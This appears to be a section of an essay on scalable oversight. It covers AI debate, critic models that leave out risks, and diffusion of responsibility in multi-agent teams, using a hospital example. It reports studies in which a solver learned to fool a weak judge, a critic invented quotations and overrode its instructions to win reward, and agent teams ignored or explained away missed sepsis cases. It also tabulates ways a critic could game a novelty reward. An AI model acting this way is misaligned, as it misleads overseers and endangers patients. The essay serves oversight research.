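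Many early experiments used a reading test in which the debaters could see a story and the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer, across a wider range of tasks. Debate generally did better than consultancy, but when the judge could see all the information, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer without a debate.

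This result is more encouraging for omissions than for debate in general, because debate helped most when the judge lacked facts that the debaters could supply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in a 2023 study with human judges, many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to point out that evidence. However, these are source-bound omissions, since the missing facts were in a text that both debaters had. The 2023 study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also acknowledges that it did not show debate extracts everything the debaters know.

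Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

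Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related point that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was far from statistically significant. So there is no good evidence that hearing one missing fact helps judges with facts that nobody mentioned.

Much of the back-and-forth in a debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. An officer who only wants a better verdict could therefore ask for one independent critique. However, these models were not trained to debate, so the result does not test Irving and colleagues' argument, which is about what models learn when they train against each other.

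Kenton and colleagues tested such training. One model learned both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. More importantly, accuracy held up with a critic as training continued, whereas without one the solver learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell.

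The critic sometimes won by pointing out steps that the solver had skipped, but Kenton and colleagues counted correct answers and verdicts, not the share of skipped steps that the critic caught. Recchia and colleagues observe that most work on overseeing AI likewise asks whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less asks whether they identify the real problem. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) forbids its debaters from introducing new evidence, which makes sense for studying bias but rules out a test of omissions.

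### Critics that learn to keep quiet

Most critics in daily use don't take part in debates, and their developers may train them on what users like. That can teach a critic to be agreeable. For example, users of OpenAIReview voted down some comments that were probably correct. A critic trained on those votes would learn to leave such comments out.

Penalties for false alarms also encourage silence. A critic that loses three times as much for an invalid point as it earns for a valid one should raise a point only when it is more than 75% sure, even if the point is about a risk as serious as hoarding. Overseers tend to encourage this silence without meaning to, because they notice false alarms but can't penalize a critic for omitting a risk they don't know about.

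In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The reward overrode even a version of the instructions that told the critic to confirm correct solutions. So the people who train a critic may have more influence on what it mentions than an officer who asks it to "be thorough."

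Rewarding objections can also encourage bad ones. The critic learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but they acknowledge that a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. It also has little room for a long list of missing risks.

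### When every agent leaves it to the others

A hospital might divide the work among several agents, as Wu's results on AI reviewers with different specialities would suggest. Each agent may then treat a problem outside its own task as someone else's responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Aligning AI Teams*. It is called diffusion of responsibility in research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

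In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five models, comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. With three of the models, the team's program caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model.

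Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program on patient data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When an agent in a team noticed this, it was less likely to try to fix the problem and might ignore it, explain it away or pass it on. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points. Once the researchers accounted for differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the advantage shrank to 4 points, which could be chance.

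Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work | Did not close the gap, even when reviewers had to consider the safety of the whole system |
| A group chat | Helped partly with two models |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
| One programmer is the safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three models, less consistently with the other two |
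| The manager writes a safety document | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| A safety lead and a safety document | Brought every model's team back to the single agent's level |

Assigning responsibility often worked when it went to one agent but failed when it went to everyone. The document didn't lead agents to test more or find more problems, so it seems to have helped by making them more cautious.

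The same combination was the most reliable on a second task, building a news recommender, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, so a team's behaviour on one task doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another. All the models were from Anthropic, and the researchers measured how safe the finished programs were, not how many risks the agents mentioned. Still, if the hospital uses several specialised critics, it would be sensible to give one the job of checking the whole plan for risks that the others' tasks don't cover, and the authority to send the plan back.

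### Paying for points the overseer missed

A more direct way to encourage completeness is to reward a critic for valid points that are not yet on the overseer's list:

reward = total severity of new valid points − penalty × number of invalid points

Suppose critic A raises 20 of the hospital's 30 risks, including 9 that the officer missed, while critic B raises 12, all of which the officer missed. A scores higher, 20 to 12, if critics are rewarded for every valid point, but B scores higher, 12 to 9, if they are rewarded only for points the officer missed and all risks are equally severe. Rewarding only missed points also gives a critic a reason to keep raising objections after its first good one, and an attacker in a debate may not have that reason.

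The closest existing method is *MADA-RL* (2026), which trains critics to be right when other models are wrong. Several models answer a question, and the critic then gives its own answer. The main part of its reward is

2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0 − share of the other models that were right)

A correct critic therefore scores 1.5 if only a quarter of the other models were right, but 0.5 if three-quarters were. This rewards correct answers that are unusual rather than the discovery of missing considerations, and it requires an answer key.

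A critic could game a reward for new points in several ways:

| Trick | Hospital example | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one risk into many | Listing the hoarding of insulin, antibiotics and saline separately | Merge related points before counting |
| Adding trivia | Objecting to the dashboard's colour | Weight points by severity |
| Rewording a risk already on the list | Calling an oversized order a "volume anomaly" | Compare each point with the officer's saved list |
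| Inventing risks that are hard to check | Describing a supplier's secret rationing policy | Ask for evidence and penalise invalid points |
| Creating gaps to find later | Helping to write the officer's list and leaving out hoarding | Have the officer write the list without the critic |

The drawback of asking for evidence is that it favours risks a critic can prove with a witness over risks, like hoarding, that remain a matter of judgement. Training on planted omissions would provide an answer key, but the critic might learn to spot traces of the deletions. Some training plans should have nothing removed, and the critic should be rewarded for adding nothing to them. Otherwise it may learn to object to everything, like the model that Zouak and colleagues trained only on counterexamples.

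The grader also affects which points the critic learns to raise. An officer who has never thought about supply chains may mark a point about hoarding as invalid, and the critic would then lose reward for the kind of point it is supposed to find. Someone from the purchasing department would be a better grader for that risk.
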